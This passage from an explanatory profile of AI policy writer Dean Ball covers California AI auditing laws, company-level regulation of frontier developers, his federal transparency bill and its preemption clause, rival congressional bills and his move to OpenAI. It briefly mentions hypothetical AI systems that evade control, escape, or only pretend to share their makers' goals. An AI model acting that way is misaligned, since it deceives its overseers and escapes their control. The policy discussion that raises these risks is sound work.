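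That is close to what the bill's opponents had wanted. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards, and that a safe harbor was unnecessary. Developers still have some reasons to volunteer, since an audit may impress customers or a jury. But Ball had called the safe harbor the primary incentive for joining, and California will now test his proposed institutions without it.

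The bill's supporters changed too. By 2026 they included various AI safety groups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI, where Ball was working by then, backed both the bill and a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both because it feared a separate Californian standard, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

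### Regulating companies instead of models

A law for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, has to define which companies it covers. SB 1047 defined them mainly by the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the definition should instead depend on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, disagrees with Ball on tort liability, and the two take no position in the paper on how strict the rules should be. The same trigger could be used for rules ranging from a duty to publish safety information to constant inspections like those at nuclear plants.

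Their best evidence against computing thresholds is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, but it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it spent more time reasoning before it answered, which takes extra computing that a training threshold does not count.

Even measuring the computing used to train a model is hard. A company may use one model to generate training data for another, and a law has to specify whether that computing counts. It also has to deal with training runs that fail and restart, and with models that keep learning after release. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered. Regulating only models with proven dangerous abilities would not help either, because developers would then have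 a reason not to look for those abilities.

Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A foreign spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which the law regulates as institutions because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold, regulation would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or planned to in the current one.

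A company might split itself up to stay below the limit. They reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities will spread to companies too small for the law to cover. Ball's own forecast in the private governance paper strengthens this objection, since he expected any given ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to build would cost about $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after that. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer." They recommend spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and argue that rules for the largest companies would still be needed because the newest dangers will appear there first. That seems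 right, but it makes company-level regulation more useful for learning about a danger early than for containing it.

### A federal bill

Ball used the company-level trigger in the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which he wrote at FAI that autumn. Large developers would have to publish more about what they were doing. In exchange, Congress would stop states from regulating developers in certain areas for three years, an override of state law called preemption.

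The bill has no safe harbor. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball described a "change of heart" about the common law, which is made by judges and includes most tort law. He now thought it would probably serve the country well for the next few years and perhaps much longer, though it might eventually need deep changes. In his bill, he would only ask courts to consider how a developer had distributed a model and who controlled it when the harm occurred.

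The first publication duty concerns catastrophes, which the bill defines as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. It applies to any developer that has spent at least $1 billion in total on frontier AI research over the past 36 months. The developer must publish a safety and security framework that states which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and when it would stop training or withhold a model. Ball had been arguing for mandatory transparency since a 2024 article with Daniel Kokotajlo. He said this part of the bill built on SB 53, the law Newsom signed in September 2025.

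The second duty is to publish a model specification, a document stating how an AI is meant to behave. It must list the rules that users can't override, explain whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and include an annex on protecting minors. The duty applies to developers of any size whose language models are designed mainly for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States whose products minors might foreseeably use. According to Ball, only OpenAI was publishing such a document at the time.

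Suppose a company called Lantern spent $200 million on frontier research three years ago, $350 million two years ago and $500 million last year. Because the total is $1.05 billion, the bill would require Lantern to publish a safety framework within 120 days after that total first appears in its audited accounts. Moving half the research to a subsidiary would not help, because the bill adds their spending together. Lantern's chatbot averages 18 million American users a month, too few to require a model specification, but Lantern would need one if it released a language model designed to teach eight-year-olds to read.

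Ball chose separate thresholds because some companies meet only one of them. He expected Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, to have enough users to have to publish a specification but too little research spending to have to publish a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence, would have to publish a safety framework but not a specification.

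The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce both duties with fines and court orders, as it does other rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. But nobody would routinely check whether a company followed its own framework. The bill only requires the company to explain when and how it will use outside evaluators. Ball complained about the same gap in state law a few months later.

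### Would the bill override SB 53?

The preemption clause covers algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. It applies only where a state law regulates how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still decide how therapists or schools use AI, and could apply their ordinary consumer protection and civil rights laws.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also creates a system for reporting safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2025). The federal bill says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing disclosure mandates, which it defines to include requirements to disclose "safety or impact assessments." On a plain reading, California would have to stop enforcing at least part of SB 53's publication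 requirement for three years.

There are two arguments against that reading. First, the clause covers only "new substantive obligations," and a court might decide that an obligation predating the federal law is not new. Second, Ball wrote in his own explanation that no such state laws may be "enacted" during the three years, which would leave existing laws alone. But judges give more weight to a statute's text than to its author's newsletter, and the word "enforce" would add very little if the clause reached only future laws. If Ball wanted to spare SB 53, he should have written an exemption into the bill.

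The practical loss would be modest because the federal framework duty has many of the same requirements. The whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the four subjects. It is less certain whether the incident-reporting requirements would survive, and this matters more because the bill creates no separate federal duty to report incidents.

The clause would not stop another SB 1047. A state could still require developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, or to build in a way to shut a model down, because neither requirement is on the list. Ball writes in his newsletter that the aim is to prevent states from making developers change their systems for local customers, but his text would have done less than that.

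### What Congress is considering instead

Ball's proposed trade was far more modest than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected 99-1 in 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a similar exchange in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In return, large developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and report critical incidents, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. The draft also required outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. It required more of developers than Ball's proposal did, and it would have limited the states more because it was not confined to four subjects, as his was.

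By December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Ball's bill would not have given the FTC that power. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act comes closest to Ball's approach because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is much further from it because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, while Ball's bill includes an explicit preference for tort law over licensing.

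The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Ball might accept part of the liability provision, because even his 2025 safe harbor proposal left a developer fully exposed to lawsuits if its model escaped.

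## Has he brought the tech right and AI safety researchers closer together?

Ball has worked closely with people on the tech right and with AI safety researchers, but there is little evidence that he has brought the two groups closer together. In 2024 he reached a detailed agreement with a well-known AI safety researcher, and he has since advised safety organizations and held a fellowship at one of Washington's best-known conservative think tanks. But the laws that followed also had other causes, and the people on the right who have turned against AI companies are mostly populists and social conservatives, many of whom distrust the tech right.

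### The article with Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, where he forecast how AI would develop and worked on what policies the company should adopt. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost hope that OpenAI would handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from disparaging the company, although refusing put shares worth millions of dollars at risk. After a public outcry, OpenAI changed its policy and he kept the shares, as he recounted in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a joint interview with Ball on The Cognitive Revolution.

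The two men had disagreed about SB 1047, and neither had changed his mind. But in private they found that they agreed about a good deal else. A few weeks after Newsom's veto they set this out in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which also ran in Time. They argued that the public can't decide how to regulate something it can't see. The leading companies now published little of their research, so a company could build a system of "world-changing capability" that nobody knew about except its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials. They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or lawmakers could require:

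- **New capabilities.** A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it had achieved this, and it could report anonymously through the federal AI Safety Institute.
- **Model specifications.** A company would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Users could then tell intended behavior from unintended behavior, outsiders could spot mistakes, and citizens would know what rules increasingly powerful systems were supposed to obey.
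- **Safety cases.** A company would publish its reasons for believing that a model will pursue the intended goals, or at least that it won't cause a catastrophe. It could black out trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, with the final text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

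Neither man appears to have conceded anything in this list. Ball had already praised SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its requirement to publish safety plans, and Kokotajlo still thought the bill was good. They also wanted transparency for somewhat different reasons. Kokotajlo feared that a company might build a system that only pretended to share its makers' goals, while Ball worried more about who would hold the power.

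In the interview, Ball did praise a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo had forecast the coming years of AI, and said its accuracy made it hard for him to dismiss Kokotajlo's catastrophic scenarios. He still thought people exaggerated both the promise and the danger of AI, because institutions are so slow to adopt new technology. Kokotajlo said his own biggest mistake was expecting governments to use AI heavily for propaganda and censorship by 2024. The technology was good enough, but governments mostly hadn't used it that way, which lends Ball's view some support.

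The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, liked the four measures but thought they required too little. He doubted that companies would always follow them in good faith, and he also wanted mandatory testing by outsiders. The measure on new capabilities is especially easy to evade, since a company can avoid ever having to report anything by setting a high enough threshold in its own safety plan. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded an AI policy think tank, made a similar complaint about the whole industry in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." By early 2026, Ball had come to agree and was calling for outside bodies to check the companies' promises.

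His 2025 draft bill was less ambitious than the article. It would have required model specifications from only some developers. It called for safety frameworks instead of safety cases, and a framework need not argue that any particular model is safe. Neither of the bill's publication duties would have protected whistleblowers or required developers to disclose new capabilities promptly.

### What he told each side

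Ball's ties to safety organizations go well beyond one article. According to his own biography, he has advised METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside checks of AI developers. He has also advised the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which runs a conference called The Curve, and taught a course on frontier AI governance at Yale Law School. People who take catastrophic risks seriously evidently find him worth listening to, but this is evidence only about Ball, not about others on the tech right.

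At The Curve in October 2025, Ball proposed an alliance between the two sides, which he called "accelerationists" and "AI safetyists." In *The Future and Its Friends*, Ball (2025) argued that they had more in common with each other than with everyone else. Both welcome radical technological change, he said, and most people will resist it. He gave the example of modern laboratories, which are built for people to analyze samples one at a time, and compared this to baking 1,000 cakes a day by buying 1,000 household ovens. His greatest worry was that existing institutions would fight the scientific equivalent of a cake factory. Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute republished the essay and called it "beautiful."

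Ball's practical offer was less attractive to safety researchers than the sentiment behind it. He wanted the alliance to start with federal preemption of "problematic" state AI laws and pointed to his own draft bill. But California had enacted SB 53 less than two weeks earlier, so his bill's safety framework would mostly have given safety advocates something they had just won, in return for three years of limits on what states could do next. Ball acknowledged that the two sides might one day have to become rivals, but he wanted them to work together until then.

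A month before, he had spoken to a very different audience at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, in a session on technology and the family. He opened the speech, posted as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), by arguing that nobody would raise a child without believing the future had something to offer. But he called the bright future he envisioned "fragile" and warned that "a tiny error" could send society down a deeply wrong path. Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, quoted the warning in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* and found Ball's panel more nuanced than much of the conference, though still wary.

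Many of the other speakers were openly hostile to the industry. Senator Josh Hawley said that AI threatened the common man's liberty. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, told the audience it was "looking into a bottomless pit," according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. Michael Toscano, who sat on Ball's panel, suggested that conservatives ally with labor unions. Meanwhile, the heads of the largest technology companies were gathering a few blocks away for dinner with the president. Littlejohn saw the two events as an illustration of the rift between the tech right and social conservatives.

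The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also came to the conference to win conservatives over to AI safety, but took the opposite approach from Ball. He called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation." He posted the speech on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Kaj Sotala commented there that appealing to conservatives in their own language was a laudable goal, but objected that much of the talk demonized people who build AI. Ball's speech was closer to what Sotala had hoped for, though Miller's fit the mood of the conference better.

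Ball is hopeful about AI and also thinks it could go badly, so his two messages are compatible in his own beliefs. Building a coalition around them is harder, because in October he asked safety researchers to join him against people who would defend existing institutions from AI, and a fair number of those people had been in his audience in September.

He still kept up his ties to traditional conservatives. On March 10, 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026) announced that he would be a visiting fellow in its Center for Technology and the Human Person. Heritage's executive vice president, Derrick Morgan, said that Ball understood the technology and "the ideological fault lines as well as anyone," and hoped he would help ensure that America, not China, shaped AI's future. Ball said that the American right must take a leading role in deciding which values guide AI. The announcement came eight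 days after he had attacked the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so criticizing a Republican administration had not made him unwelcome at Heritage.

### Who changed policy?

The best-known alliance between the right and critics of the AI industry formed without Ball. In the summer of 2025, it defeated the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists unlikely allies against the ban, including Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. Ball was drafting the AI Action Plan at the time. The tech right tends to like measures such as the ban, so its defeat brought safety advocates closer to a different part of the right.

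SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, as Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed, but the final version of SB 1047 contained both ideas before the two men wrote their article. Many other people were also asking for transparency by 2025. Transformer names the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the researcher Gary Marcus, who is usually skeptical of safety concerns, alongside Ball and Kokotajlo. The companies' own conduct also strengthened the case for disclosure rules. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report. Ball may have made disclosure rules more respectable among people who had opposed SB 1047, but nobody has shown that he changed any legislator's vote.

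His influence on SB 813, California's law on private AI auditors, is more plausible because the bill closely resembled his private governance proposal, though he had no part in drafting it. The coalition that eventually backed it joined safety groups with one large AI company, OpenAI. That support was useful, but it was not an agreement between safety groups and the tech right.

If Ball brought the two groups closer together, the Action Plan is still the most likely way he did it, because he held the draft and the plan included several safety measures. In June 2026 he estimated that the government had done 30 to 40 percent of what he had hoped for from the plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The successes he named were nuclear energy, connecting power plants and data centers to the grid, and military use of AI, none of which is a safety measure. The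 federal center that was supposed to test models for dangerous capabilities faced an uncertain future.

### The move to OpenAI

On June 18, 2026, Ball announced that he would lead a new team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that the team would work on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, the effects of AI on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It would draft proposals for legislation and help set the company's internal rules. He would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

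Ball told Labenz that a separate department, Global Affairs, run by Chris Lehane, would still handle lobbying. Ball's small team would try to work out what the company would face in six to twelve months, and he expected to spend much of his time with technical staff. He would also sit on an internal committee of researchers, policy staff and others that decides some policy and governance questions.

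He gave two main reasons for going. He regards frontier AI developers as a new center of power, and compares them to the early financiers of the Dutch Republic and Britain, who traded complicated contracts before there was a central bank or a securities regulator and had to develop many of the rules themselves. Ball expects AI companies to do the same. After working both inside and outside the White House, he thought he couldn't get beyond abstract intuitions without joining one.

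His other reason was that the most important decisions may come before a model's release, when a company uses it internally to build the next one. He told Labenz that government rules apply only once a model is public. That was an overstatement, since SB 53 requires large developers to document the risks of models they use only internally, as he had written himself in February. But access to those documents still gives a state far less influence than someone who is present when the company makes its decisions.

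OpenAI approached him when he was already thinking about such a move. He told Axios that he chose the company for its record of breakthroughs and the talent of its staff. He kept his post at FAI, and *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) described the change as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit." FAI therefore has a fellow on AI policy whose main employer stands to gain or lose billions of dollars from that policy.

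### Can he still speak for himself?

Ball promised that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and said he would have turned the job down otherwise. He might have to stay silent on lawsuits, unreleased products and confidential plans. He also expected to adjust his tone to the new job, as he had at the White House, but said the choice would be his. Kwon told Axios that he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing."

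Some evidence suggests that the promise is real. OpenAI did not ask to review Ball's interview with Labenz, which took place after the announcement, and he was as blunt in it as ever. He said he would have resigned if he had still been at the White House when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He was also interested in having the Federal Trade Commission assure AI companies that it would not treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel, an idea that many safety researchers would welcome.

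But an employer can influence a writer without censoring him. Ball now has colleagues he likes, secrets to keep and a stake in the company's success, which can all affect the subjects he chooses and the arguments he finds convincing. In the same interview, he warned against anticompetitive conduct presented as safety, citing a restriction Anthropic had placed on one of its models. The example may be fair, but readers will take it differently from a man about to join Anthropic's main competitor than from a think tank scholar.

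Ball also wrote that he expected no stark disagreements with OpenAI, because he already shared many of its objectives. So if he agrees with the company in his later writing, it is hard to tell whether the job changed his views or he agreed all along. Public disagreement on something that costs OpenAI money would be much better evidence of independence.

His new position caused trouble within two weeks. In July he predicted on X that the Trump administration would eventually discourage the use of Chinese AI models by making it legally risky, and called this "their best strategy." David Sacks, who had worked with him on the Action Plan, asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI competes with the Chinese models and would have benefited. Ball replied that he was describing a likely policy and did not recommend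 discouraging Chinese models without good justification, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official at the center of the Anthropic dispute, joined in and called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot." Michael already had a grievance. A month earlier, on Labenz's podcast, Ball had mocked him for complaining that Anthropic's chief executive was slow to return his calls. Sacks's question is more significant because Ball had thanked him warmly on leaving the White House, and Sacks is about as central to the tech right as anyone in Washington. If even Sacks suspected Ball of arguing for his employer, the job had made Ball less useful as a go-between.

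Criticism from the left focused on his career path. In August the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' links to industry, listed him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), part of a catalog of the people it holds responsible for Trump's AI policy. The entry lists his jobs in government, at think tanks and at OpenAI. This history is a reasonable basis for suspecting a conflict of interest, but it does not show that he wrote the Action Plan with a future employer in mind. The path is also not limited to Republicans, since the group has counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who went to the AI industry, 22 of them to OpenAI.

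OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting him. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to go public and was "recruiting for the rules as hard as for the research." A former White House adviser whom safety researchers also respect is valuable to such a company, whether or not he tempers his writing to suit it.

Ball has kept looking for language that can appeal to more than one side. At Harvard in October, he said that people could use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded," The Harvard Crimson reported. His speech in defense of "human primacy" could appeal to conservatives like Rachel Bovard, the organizer of the National Conservatism conference, who had declared a year earlier that there could be no transhuman conservatism. It could also appeal to safety researchers who fear losing control of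 AI. He scolded people in the AI industry who had accepted that machines would take over, and some of them belong to the tech right.
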